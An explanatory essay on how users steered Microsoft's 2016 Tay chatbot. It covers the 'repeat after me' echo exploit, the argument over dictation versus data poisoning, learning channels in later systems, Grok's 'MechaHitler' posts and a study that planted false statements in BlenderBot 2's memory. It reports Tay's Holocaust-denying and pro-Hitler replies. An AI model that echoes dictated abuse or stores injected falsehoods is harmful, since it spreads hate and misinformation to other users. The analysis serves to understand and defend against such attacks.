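# Microsoft's Tay chatbot and how users can steer a system that learns from them

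## What happened to Tay in March 2016

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after people on Twitter had got it to deny the Holocaust, praise Hitler and insult women by name. Microsoft had advertised Tay as a system that improved by talking to people, so many newspapers reported that the public had taught it to hate in less than a day. People have cited Tay ever since as a warning about systems that learn from their users.

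Tay is an awkward example of this, though, because much of the abuse came from a command that made the bot repeat whatever a user typed, and repeating a sentence once is not the same as learning it. If people outside a company can deliberately use what they type to change how its system later treats everyone else, the company no longer has sole control over what it has released. Making the system repeat their words also does damage, but only through the repeated messages.

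### The bot that Microsoft advertised

Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing search engine team built Tay. They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, with slang, emoji and a tagline that promised "zero chill". People could talk to it on Twitter, in public or by direct message, and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The Next Web (2016) reported at launch that users could also ask Tay to tell jokes and stories, play games, read horoscopes and comment on photos.

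Microsoft revealed little about how Tay was built. According to Tay's About page, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai*, the main source was anonymised public data that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", and a staff that included improvisational comedians contributed further material. On launch day, Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that the company had not detailed which AI techniques it used.

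Microsoft promoted Tay mainly on its ability to learn from conversation. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", Microsoft wrote on the official site, "so the experience can be more personalized for you." Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduced this text. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, had said nearly the same thing in an interview before the release.

Tay had a successful model in XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had launched in China in 2014 and that was by then chatting with some 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later wrote that the company had wondered whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". The environment was different in a way that bears on what followed. As Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*,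 pointed out, XiaoIce drew its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who set out to feed it abuse. So XiaoIce's clean record said little about how a similar bot would fare on Twitter. (It had trouble of its own later: it went offline for a time in 2017 and afterwards sidestepped questions that contained politically sensitive terms. Microsoft spun the business off in 2020.)

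### The sixteen hours

Tay posted its first tweet, "hello world" with a globe emoji, at 8:14 a.m. on Wednesday 23 March, according to the Know Your Meme wiki entry *Tay AI*. Technology sites gave the bot friendly early coverage, and users tried out its jokes and typing style.

The best chronology of the afternoon comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who went through the tweets and message-board threads a few days later on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread he found about Tay was posted at 11:00 on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people they see as respectable. He gives no time zone, but it was probably Pacific, since Know Your Meme puts the first post there at about 2 pm Eastern. The thread drew 315 replies. People posted screenshots of their exchanges with the bot and pushed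 it towards the board's favourite themes, including Hitler and Gamergate (an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world). Thomas thought they did this more or less at random, without knowing how Tay worked.

Then, at about 16:50 on the same clock, a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me". After sending it, a user could send any sentence and Tay would post it from its own account. Five minutes later, somebody had explained the trick on 4chan, with an example showing that it worked.

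Word spread from there to 8chan, a similar forum, and among Twitter users who had seen the results. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one of these users, who first tried to get an antisemitic remark from Tay by asking for its opinion. When Tay declined to comment, the user switched to "repeat after me" and got the remark. Users also exploited Tay's photo feature, which circled a face in a picture and put a caption over it, by sending it pictures of Hitler. Tay did have some safeguards. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had filters for vulgarity, and it gave prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014.

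Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets, one of which had called for genocide. They also seem to have corrected some of Tay's answers by hand, although Microsoft did not confirm this. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) inferred it from a change in the bot's replies. After a long campaign by users to make it endorse Gamergate, Tay began to answer questions on the subject with one of a couple of almost identical rejections. By then Tay had already reached some of Gamergate's targets. The game developer Zoë Quinn posted a screenshot of an insult that the bot had tweeted at Quinn after another user prompted it.

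Shortly after midnight Tay posted a sleepy goodbye, and Microsoft took it offline. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported the next morning that Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 a minute, far too many for any team to have read before they went out. The "repeat after me" trick circulated publicly for only about the last four hours of Tay's run, if Thomas's times are Pacific and the sign-off was just past midnight Eastern. That reading of the times fits a run of 16 hours.

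The Verge searched the account and found that many of the nastiest tweets were copied in this way. The Verge and the Post also found offensive replies that nobody had asked the bot to repeat, and people have argued since about how to interpret them.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft explained Tay's behaviour three times in two days, and its explanation changed. In its first statement, on 24 March, Microsoft said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and added that these responses reflected how some people were interacting with it. In a second statement that day, which TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* printed, the company dropped that wording and blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

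Lee gave a full account on Friday 25 March in a post on the company's blog titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", which he said did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay. He said the team had stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions and prepared for many types of abuse, but "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" and said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values".

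Microsoft conceded that it had missed a vulnerability but did not say what it was, as the Post and Vanian both remarked at the time. A reader in March 2016 would naturally have assumed it was "repeat after me", and that is probably right, but Lee's post never mentions the phrase. Microsoft has also not made clear whether the repeating was a programmed feature or something the bot had picked up from data. It did not publish the training data either, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) complained that the company had identified it only as "public data".

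"Coordinated attack" may also be too strong a term. People on 4chan did coordinate loosely by swapping methods and showing off results. But in the threads Thomas describes, they seem to have been experimenting with Tay without a plan until one person found a weakness and the rest copied him.

Lee closed by returning to the idea of learning. He wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which made the challenges as much social as technical. This description fits a system that changes with what its users say to it better than it fits a bot with an exploitable command. The post does not make clear which of the two Microsoft thought it had built.

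### The accidental return, and Zo

On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay's Twitter account back on during testing. The bot posted a few messages about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. The tweets mentioned the account's own name, so they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot down again, made the account private and never relaunched Tay.

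Tay's successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016, first on Kik and later on other services, including Facebook Messenger, GroupMe and Twitter. Microsoft made Zo much more cautious than Tay, and it refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when a user mentioned them harmlessly. But these restrictions sometimes failed. In 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter in a conversation about healthcare that the Qur'an was violent. Microsoft wound Zo down during 2019.

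### What "learning" can mean in a chatbot

"The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" could describe several quite different systems, and a few terms are enough to distinguish them.

*Training* is the process by which a program extracts patterns from examples. *TayAndYou*, a technical critique from the week of Tay's release, explains the idea using a very simple case, Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted to the discussion network Usenet in 1984. It counted which words tended to follow which. Suppose its examples contain the words "once upon a" 100 times, followed 98 times by "time" and twice by "midnight". In training, the program records that after "once upon a" the chance of "time" is 0.98 and the chance of "midnight" is 0.02.

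Those recorded numbers are a small version of a model's *weights*, the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. Changing the 0.98 to 0.5 would make the program write different stories. A modern neural network has a great many weights, and they don't correspond to phrases so neatly, but they play the same role.

*Context* is the text a model takes as input when it produces a reply. If a user writes that her dog is called Biscuit and asks for the dog's name two messages later, a chatbot can answer correctly because the earlier message is still in its context. The model's weights haven't changed, so another user who asks in a separate conversation won't get the dog's name, and neither will the first user once the message has dropped out of the context.

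With *online learning*, the developer lets the system update itself from each new interaction while people are using it. If 100 users of the story program write "once upon a Tuesday" one afternoon, and the program adds each message to its counts as it arrives, then by evening "Tuesday" has a chance of 0.50 and "time" has dropped to 0.49. A stranger who has never heard of the joke will then get "Tuesday" about half the time.

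*Periodic retraining* puts a delay, and usually a person, between users' messages and changes to the system. The developer collects interactions for a while, then trains on them in a batch before the next release. The same 100 messages would sit in a log, and the stranger that evening would still get "time". "Tuesday" could appear in next month's version unless somebody looked through the log first and removed the joke.

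Microsoft's publicity fits more than one of these. Lee's "feed off" and the first statement's "as it learns" both suggest online learning. But the privacy notice, which Windows Central's *Microsoft launches its Twitter, Kik and GroupMe AI chatbot Tay* quoted, said that the company might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year "to help improve the service", which sounds more like periodic retraining. So does a spokeswoman's remark that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", which the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer quoted in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). The notice also said that Tay might build a simple profile of each user. Such a profile could make the bot seem smarter to that user without changing the model's weights or affecting anyone else's conversations.

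Chatbots also differ in whether they retrieve sentences or generate them. A retrieval bot matches what the user typed to a stored reply. ALICE, an open-source chatbot from around the turn of the century, does this with a long list of rules. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas describes typing "repeat after me" into a public copy of ALICE and getting three dots, the stored reply for that phrase. Another rule made it return whatever words came after "repeat this". A person wrote everything such a bot posts, either in advance or a moment earlier. A generative bot composes its reply a word at a time from its weights and its context, as Mark V. Shaney did crudely and neural networks do far better, and it can produce a sentence that nobody has ever written.

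One product can both retrieve stored text and generate new text, and Tay's prepared answers on Eric Garner show that it had at least some stored text. It is less clear how Tay produced its other replies. *TayAndYou* speculates that the bot was built around a neural network, but also reports that one apparently witty answer duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. A retrieval system would routinely produce such copies, but so would a generative model that had memorised parts of its training data, so the duplicate alone does not show which method produced the reply.

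## Whether Tay learned the abuse or repeated it on command

The simplest explanation of Tay's abusive tweets is a fixed rule that made the bot post whatever a user sent after "repeat after me". This is *dictation*, which means getting a system to output given words once, with no lasting change to the system. If dictation accounts for all the abuse, every abusive tweet should follow a user's message containing the same words, and Tay should not have changed between morning and evening.

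Tay might also have stored users' sentences and reused them later with other people, as several older chatbots did. According to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), Jabberwacky and its successor Cleverbot save new lines, send them to later users, and then treat those users' answers as suitable replies. Robby Garner's FRED began with a library of basic responses and picked up new phrases from anyone willing to teach it. If Tay worked this way, some of its abusive messages should be copies or near copies of what users had typed earlier in the day, sent to people who had typed nothing similar.

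Most newspapers assumed a different process, in which users' messages changed Tay's weights. This kind of learning changes how likely a model is to put certain words together, and it doesn't have to preserve any particular sentence. If the newspapers were right, Tay should have begun to write abuse that nobody had typed, mostly on subjects users had pressed it about, and to write more of it as the day went on.

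An echo rule can send abuse only to the person who has just dictated it, while stored sentences or changed weights can lead a chatbot to abuse other people too. The tweets that matter most are therefore those in which Tay was offensive, unprompted, to someone who had not supplied the offensive material. These tweets alone do not show that Tay learned abuse from its users, because Microsoft had built it from a large body of public text before release, and any abuse left in that text could also have reached users who had not supplied it. There would also have to be evidence that Tay would not have given the same reply when it was first released, before users had talked to it.

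### The case for dictation

Davi Ottenheimer advised anyone who saw an offensive Tay tweet to ask for the whole thread. On flyingpenguin, he described how users would dictate a remark to Tay and then take a screenshot of only its final message, which made it look as if the bot had come up with the words itself. Ottenheimer called the repeat command a backdoor and compared it to a shop's card reader that still accepts test cards, so anyone who gets one can use it to buy things.

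Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of items and that "it was almost always dictation". That would be a large share of everything Tay sent, and if his reading is right, dictation explains most of the abuse. His claim is hard to check because he posted only what he called a "small non-random sample" and gave no tally of the exceptions. The exceptions matter because a few dozen undictated tweets might be enough to show that Tay was also learning, even if thousands of others were dictated.

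Russell Thomas's evidence bears more directly on learning because it concerns timing. According to his chronology on Exploring Possibility Space, people from 4chan had been talking to Tay about Hitler and similar themes for nearly six hours before anyone found "repeat after me". Thomas looked at the replies they got and concluded that they had not poisoned the bot. Its replies gave them some laughs, but he saw no sign that Tay was becoming like them.

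This is strong evidence against the popular story, in which trolls could make Tay abusive within an afternoon just by talking to it, but weaker evidence against slower learning. At its average rate, Tay would have sent some 35,000 tweets in those six hours, while the first 4chan thread drew only a few hundred replies. Even if the thread's readers sent Tay a few thousand messages, these would have been a small part of its input, and a model that changed in proportion might not have changed enough for someone scrolling through its replies to notice.

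Thomas also changed his mind in public, which makes his account more useful. He first wrote that dictation did poison Tay. He thought the dictated text went into the bot's language system, where it became "reusable and remixable", and that Tay reinforced such phrases the more the trolls used them. He then looked for later uses of the dictated text, found none, and added an update to the post: "I now think that the previous paragraph is wrong." As far as he could tell, Tay had repeated each text only straight after the prompt, and people had then spread it by retweeting it or posting pictures of it.

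So Thomas had searched for evidence that would have supported his own published view and found none. But his search was incomplete. Microsoft had been deleting the worst tweets since the day of the release, and he could recover at least one thread only from Google's cache. He could not see what Tay sent on Kik or GroupMe. He also wrote that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and might be wrong.

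Ottenheimer and Thomas also don't count as two separate confirmations, because Thomas started from Ottenheimer's discovery and Ottenheimer then cited Thomas's posts as "scientific proof" of it. The Verge's own search of the account is more independent, but it found that copying explained "many" of the nastiest tweets, a weaker claim than "almost always".

Thomas left open the possibility that trolls can poison a bot. He quoted a developer, known only as bitshepard, whose chatbot became casually racist a day or two after he switched it on. The developer traced the change in the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot had improved but still occasionally said something racist. This story comes from an anonymous comment on the forum Hacker News, so it proves little. However, NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes a similar case, a program called Bot or Not? that learned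 from earlier conversations and went wrong, and later experiments in retraining chatbots on their conversations found that abuse can spread this way. In bitshepard's account, the abuse outlasted the user who supplied it, reached other people, and could be traced to its source in the logs. Nobody has published evidence of a similar pattern for Tay.

### Whether the command came from ALICE

Thomas thought he had found the source of Tay's "repeat after me" feature. After a reader told him that older chatbots had a similar feature, he looked up the rules of ALICE, the open-source chatbot, and found entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". On Exploring Possibility Space, he inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE's rule library "or similar" for part of Tay and had carelessly left old rules in, and Ottenheimer treated this inference as settled.

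The evidence doesn't support the idea that Tay's repeating behaviour came from ALICE's rules very well. In Thomas's own trial, ALICE answered "repeat after me" with only three dots, and in the version of the rules he found online, the stored reply continued with a request to have a conversation and stop playing word games. The "repeat this" rule did echo text, but only text in the same message as the command, whereas Tay accepted the command in one message and echoed the next. To get Tay's behaviour from ALICE's rules, a Microsoft programmer would have had to replace a refusal with an acceptance and add a second step, which would have been about as much work as writing the rule from scratch.

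The weakness of the ALICE theory does little to undermine the broader idea that the command was a rule. Thomas argued separately that "repeat after me" is an order, and that software that learns to chat is poorly suited to obeying orders. Tay's almost identical answers on Gamergate show that it contained other fixed rules. BuzzFeed News described "repeat after me" as a call-and-response game, one of the bot's playful functions, so it may have been a deliberate amusement rather than a leftover. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes more cautiously that the public does not know whether the ability was built in or learned. That is true, but reliably copying any sentence a user sends is easy to do with a rule and would be a strange thing for a bot to learn from Twitter.

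Even if a rule produced the echo, the repeated text could still have had lasting effects. Thomas guessed that developers might have used the command during testing to feed text into Tay's language system and see how it affected later conversations. If so, each sentence users dictated would have entered that system as well as being posted on Twitter. He offered no evidence for this guess, and it is hard to reconcile with his update about finding no reuse. Still, because such reuse was possible, knowing how the echo worked would not be enough to establish what Tay did with the words afterwards.

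### The case for learning

Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an "experiment in real-time machine learning", and Microsoft's launch material gave the same impression. The best-known line supporting this view comes from Kati London's interview with BuzzFeed News, which quoted her as saying that Tay gets smarter the more you talk to her. BuzzFeed News ended the quotation there, but Walker (2016), writing for the magazine *Reason*, included London's further statement that Tay gets better at talking "to you in a way that's more appropriate". The longer version could easily describe a bot that adapts to each user separately, using a profile or the earlier part of the conversation. A troll who talked to such a bot all day would make Tay nastier in his own conversations but not in anyone else's.

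BuzzFeed News also gave the fullest press account of Tay learning the abuse. It reported that users' invective was "absorbed into Tay's AI as part of her learning process", until the bot began producing it on its own. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes the same sequence, with Tay parroting at first and "ultimately generating" its own racially charged conversations. But BuzzFeed News's first example was the user who had switched to "repeat after me", and it remarked that many of the most glaring cases followed this pattern. Its other examples were captions that Tay put on pictures of Hitler. Users had supplied the pictures, so the captions don't show learning either.

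Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* that Microsoft had designed Tay to work users' text into its replies and tweets by "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". He thought this was too crude to be called learning. It would still count here as a lasting change, because one user's words would turn up in another user's conversation. But Hammond had not worked on Tay, and he cited no tweet or document to support his description.

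The view that Tay learned the abuse is probably best known to security specialists from *ATLAS* (2020), a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the collection and lists Tay under "Tay Poisoning". *Data poisoning* means placing chosen examples in a system's training data against the developer's wishes. According to MITRE, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and hostile users skewed that data by repeatedly making Tay repeat racist and offensive language. MITRE says Tay then internalised the language, which it "unpromptedly repeated during interactions with innocent users".

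If this is right, the attackers used "repeat after me" to dictate abuse that Tay then learned, and Thomas withdrew a correct claim. Both conclusions depend on the evidence behind the entry.

MITRE lists four references. Two are other databases of AI failures, and a third is Peter Lee's apology, which doesn't mention dictated text entering Tay's data. The fourth, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), is almost certainly the source of MITRE's crucial sentence. IEEE Spectrum wrote that Tay "internalized some of the language" that trolls taught it and "repeated it unprompted", and gave the example of a user who "innocently asked" a question. MITRE's sentence also mentions internalising, lack of prompting and innocence, in that order.

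*Case Studies Page*, a surviving copy of an early version of the catalogue, says that coordinated users poisoned Tay's training data and that Tay produced more objectionable material as a result. It does not mention innocent users or "repeat after me", and its only sources are Lee and IEEE Spectrum. Somebody later added those two details and the two databases, but no record of what happened inside Tay.

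The entry deserves more weight than a retelling of press reports because Microsoft contributed to it. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, Microsoft was one of the thirteen organisations that drew up the first version, and it "mined its experience with the Tay chatbot" to do so. MITRE also names Microsoft as the party that reported the incident. Microsoft's staff would have known whether they were saving Tay's conversations as training data, so the entry carries some weight on that point, and the privacy notice also suggests that they were. This leaves open whether a new version of Tay, trained on those conversations, ever talked to anyone during the 16 hours. MITRE gives no example of its own of the abuse resurfacing with innocent users, but IEEE Spectrum does.

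### The answers nobody dictated

In one exchange, a Twitter user who had been having an unremarkable chat with Tay asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, the inventor of atheism. The Guardian noticed the exchange, and The Verge cited it as evidence that some of Tay's stranger remarks were unprompted, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database. Thomas found the thread and confirmed that it did not contain the phrase "repeat after me".

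So Tay brought up Hitler with someone who had not mentioned him, which an echo rule could not do. But it may not have needed the trolls' input to do that. Thomas, writing on Exploring Possibility Space, interpreted the sentence as a typical mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. Atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler often appear together in such text, and the program fits the words into a familiar sentence pattern without understanding them. Thomas suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, the same sentence might have come out with religion, Jesus and Christianity in place of totalitarianism, Hitler and atheism. People had been arguing about Hitler and atheism online for many years before March 2016, so almost any large collection of public posts would have contained the association.

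Tay's answer about the Holocaust is more disturbing and no easier to interpret. Know Your Meme reproduces an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up, adding a clapping emoji. Wikipedia cites this as a case that did not involve the command. New America explained it as word association: Tay could recognise "Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with phrases from its training text and from text it encountered later. That explanation doesn't establish which source the phrase came from. The reply is also a stock one that would fit a question about whether almost any event had happened, so a bot could produce it without ever having encountered Holocaust denial.

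The Sociable described another case as a "learned-response". A user asked Tay whether it supported genocide, and Tay said that it did. The user's question already contained the idea, so Tay only had to agree. Agreeing is an easy way for a chatbot to keep a conversation going, and it requires only the user's message, which is part of the context. The exchange is therefore weaker evidence of learning than the Gervais answer, although it is much more offensive.

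The strongest argument that Tay's abuse came from its original training text is in *TayAndYou*, which held that the bot was "toxic before human contact" and may have done no online learning at all. It predicted that most of Tay's most notorious replies would prove to be almost exact repeats of older posts, and it documented one, the witty-seeming reply that duplicated a month-old tweet. One match is weak evidence for a claim about most of the replies, but it shows that Tay could reproduce text from before its release nearly word for word. There is no equally well documented match between a reply that no one had dictated and something a different user had typed the same day.

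That makes the training text the better explanation of the Gervais and Holocaust answers for now. It requires only the public data that Microsoft admitted using and a filter that missed some things. The learning explanation requires that the bot also took in new text within hours and used it with strangers, which is possible, but nobody has shown that it did. Tay's inconsistency also fits the training explanation. It refused to comment when one user asked about Jews but denied the Holocaust when another asked about that, and The Verge noted that it had no coherent ideology. Replies drawn from a large mixture of other people's posts would look much like this, though so might replies from a bot that had learned a little from a few trolls.

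### What Microsoft disclosed about XiaoIce

Microsoft does not appear to have published a technical account of Tay. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the closest substitute. It describes Tay's Chinese counterpart, and it makes the idea of a sentence store look much more plausible.

XiaoIce's general chat collected possible replies from three sources and ranked them. The first was a database of messages paired with replies, which the program searched by keyword and by meaning for up to 400 candidates. Microsoft had filled this database with conversations from social networks, forums and news comments, and after XiaoIce's release in 2014 it added the bot's own conversations with users. By May 2018 these conversations had added more than 30 billion pairs and supplied 70 per cent of XiaoIce's replies. The second source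 was a neural network that Microsoft had trained on the same database to write replies word by word. The third was a collection of sentences from public lectures and news articles. When all three failed, or when a user's message contained improper content, XiaoIce used replies that editors had prepared.

What people typed to XiaoIce could therefore affect later users through its database and, whenever Microsoft retrained the network, through the weights. If Tay had the same design, a dictated sentence that it echoed would have been logged as its reply to a user's message, the kind of pair that XiaoIce's database held. Tay could then have used the sentence as its own reply to somebody else. MITRE's account depends on this mechanism, and Microsoft did build something close to it in XiaoIce.

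This mechanism may not have operated in Tay's case. Zhou and colleagues describe a filter that removed inappropriate content and kept only replies that suited XiaoIce's persona, so a dictated slur would have had to pass that filter first. The new pairs also had to be added to the index before the program could find them. If Microsoft updated the index weekly, for example, Tay could not have retrieved anything users typed on 23 March before it went offline that night. A bot on its first day also has no past conversations to draw on and would have had to rely on public text, which *TayAndYou* identified as the source of the problem. All of this is inferred from a description of XiaoIce, a different bot, written two years later.

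An anonymous comment under one of Thomas's posts fits the XiaoIce design rather well. The commenter claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft Research, and said it was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Nobody has verified the commenter's identity. Even if the claim is genuine, it concerns an early version of the bot, and the commenter did not say whether the search engine's index took in new text from users while Tay was running.

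### The records that would settle it

The public evidence shows that users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets and that Tay gave at least a few offensive answers without dictation. It contains no confirmed case in which one user typed abuse during Tay's run and Tay later repeated it to another user. Such a case may still have occurred, because the searches had gaps. It is unknown whether Tay's weights or its stock of replies changed at all on 23 March.

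Microsoft could answer most of this from its own files, if it still has them. Hammond hoped in MIT Technology Review that Tay would one day return and explain the source of each of its tweets. A log of those sources would be the most direct evidence, since it would show whether a rule, a stored sentence or a model produced each reply, and when any stored sentence entered the system. A complete archive of the conversations, including the deleted tweets and the private messages on all three services, would allow a cruder test. Researchers could search everything users had sent earlier that day for the wording of each insult that Tay produced without being told to repeat it.

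Neither record would help much in detecting a change in the weights, because there might be no sentence to trace. That would take two saved copies of Tay, one from the morning of the release and one from the moment Microsoft switched it off. Someone could ask each copy the question about Ricky Gervais a thousand times. If Hitler came up in about five answers from both copies, Tay had learned nothing on the subject from its users, but if the number rose from five to fifty, Tay had learned from them and the newspapers were at least partly right.

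## Where a user's input can persist in a deployed system

Microsoft never explained where users' messages to Tay went, so saved copies of the chatbot would be valuable. Developers of newer systems have often explained where messages go, at least in outline, and researchers have tested some of those systems directly.

A *learning channel* is any path by which a user's actions change how a system behaves later. Most systems have more than one. How much a channel matters depends partly on whether the changes outlast the conversation and whether they reach other users. A troll who misuses the channel spoils only his own chat if the changes do neither, but he can alter how the system treats strangers if they do both, as newspapers thought had happened with Tay.

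A system can learn from a user without keeping what it learned once the conversation ends. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) describes AURA, a support chatbot with a table estimating how well each kind of reply will work. Through online learning, AURA adjusts the table after every exchange, according to whether the quality of the user's responses has risen or fallen. The conversation ends after at most 15 exchanges. AURA then discards the adjusted table, and the next person starts with the original.

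### Six channels

A user's words take effect fastest through the context, where they appear immediately and stay no longer than the conversation. In a private chat only that user notices the effect, but when a bot answers in a public thread, its context may include posts from several people, so one person's words can change its answer to another.

An assistant with memory saves some of what it receives as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the context of later conversations. A note can last indefinitely, and the user can usually read and delete it. It affects only one account, though someone other than the account's owner may have put it there.

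A shared store is text that a system searches on behalf of all its users. XiaoIce's database of replies was one, and the web is another for a chatbot that searches it. A user's words enter a privately run store when the operator adds them to the index, and they stay until the operator removes them. The open web has no single operator who could remove them.

In the other channels, a user's input persists by changing the model's weights. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) as its weights plus whatever it keeps outside them, such as memories or skills. Developers can let either or both change. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong, because a person can find and delete a bad sentence in a memory but can't look up where a bad influence is stored in the weights.

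When a model is periodically retrained on logged conversations, the developer can keep a conversation out of the model by deleting it from the log before the next training run. Once the model has been trained on it, the developer has to retrain without it or return to older weights.

Ratings can persist in a similar way. When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, or accepts or rejects a suggested line of code, the developer can use that rating for *preference training*, which trains a model to give the kind of answer that people rated higher. The user is usually judging text that the system wrote.

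When a system updates its weights continuously, a form of online learning, people have little time to catch a bad interaction before the system learns from it. The practical remedy is to restore a saved copy, which loses everything the system has learned since that copy was made.

| Channel | Outlasts the conversation? | Reaches other users? | How to remove the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | No | Only in a shared thread | Start a new conversation |
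| One user's memory | Yes | No | Delete the saved note |
| Shared store | Yes | Yes | Delete the entry from the store |
| Periodic retraining | Yes | Yes, from the next release | Delete the conversation before training; later, retrain or restore older weights |
| Ratings | Yes | Yes, from the next release | Discard the rating before training; later, retrain or restore older weights |
| Continuous weight updates | Yes | Yes, if users share the weights | Restore an older copy |

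These are the usual answers, but a developer can change them. For example, a household might share one memory, or a company might train separate weights for each customer.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public threads on X (formerly Twitter), much as Tay did. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compared it to Tay because both bots seemed to be taking in real-time information. That description could fit almost any of the six channels, but xAI's own explanation suggests that the channel was the context.

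According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored a set of old instructions to Grok, where they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran experiments to find out which instructions mattered and blamed three lines, which told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect "the tone, context and language of the post", and to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI wrote, Grok prioritized earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, and came to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings".

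If this is right, users' posts entered Grok only as context. Because many people write in the same thread on X, one user's post could affect Grok's answer to somebody else, but the effect would have ended with the thread. This fits xAI's repair, since the company removed the old instructions and switched the account back on, which would not have been enough if the posts had changed the weights. Gold reported for CNN, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, that xAI had frozen the public account while people could still talk to Grok privately, so the company probably thought the fault lay in how the bot handled public threads.

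xAI's explanation doesn't cover everything. Engadget noted that some of the abuse came without any prompting. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* cites the historian Angus Johnston, who disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok and called the company's account "easily falsified". According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk himself wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying trained model.

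The most likely explanation is that Grok's weights already held antisemitic material from training, and that the old instructions and hostile threads together made Grok much more likely to produce it. Some of that material may have been posts by X users, which would have reached the weights more slowly, through training, but Musk didn't say what the garbage was. None of this is evidence that posts from 8 July changed the weights that day.

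Those posts did come back through a different channel, web search. xAI launched Grok 4 that same week, and people asked it for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web and found the popular "MechaHitler" meme, according to a later xAI statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The web acted as a shared store, carrying an outburst that should have ended with its threads to a newer model and to people who had taken no part in it. xAI couldn't delete the meme, so it instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

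### False statements in BlenderBot 2's memory

BlenderBot 2, an open-source chatbot from Facebook, has an early version of the memory that many assistants now have, and outsiders can inspect how it works. A separate model processes each message individually and outputs either a short summary or nothing. Before replying, the bot ranks the saved summaries by relevance and combines the top five with the recent conversation.

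*Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether someone could use this memory to plant falsehoods. The researchers first sent the summarising model 7,178 statements about COVID-19, some true and some false, taken from tweets and headlines. It saved only 5 per cent of them. It had been trained on chats in which people described themselves, so it mostly picked out personal facts. When the researchers joined each statement to a remark about ice cream, it saved 93 per cent.

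Atkins and colleagues then paired 15 false statements with 10 personal ones. In 114 of the 150 combinations, the falsehood ended up in memory. All ten attempts to store the claim that the Earth is flat succeeded, while one version of the claim that climate change is a scam failed every time. The researchers could not explain the difference.

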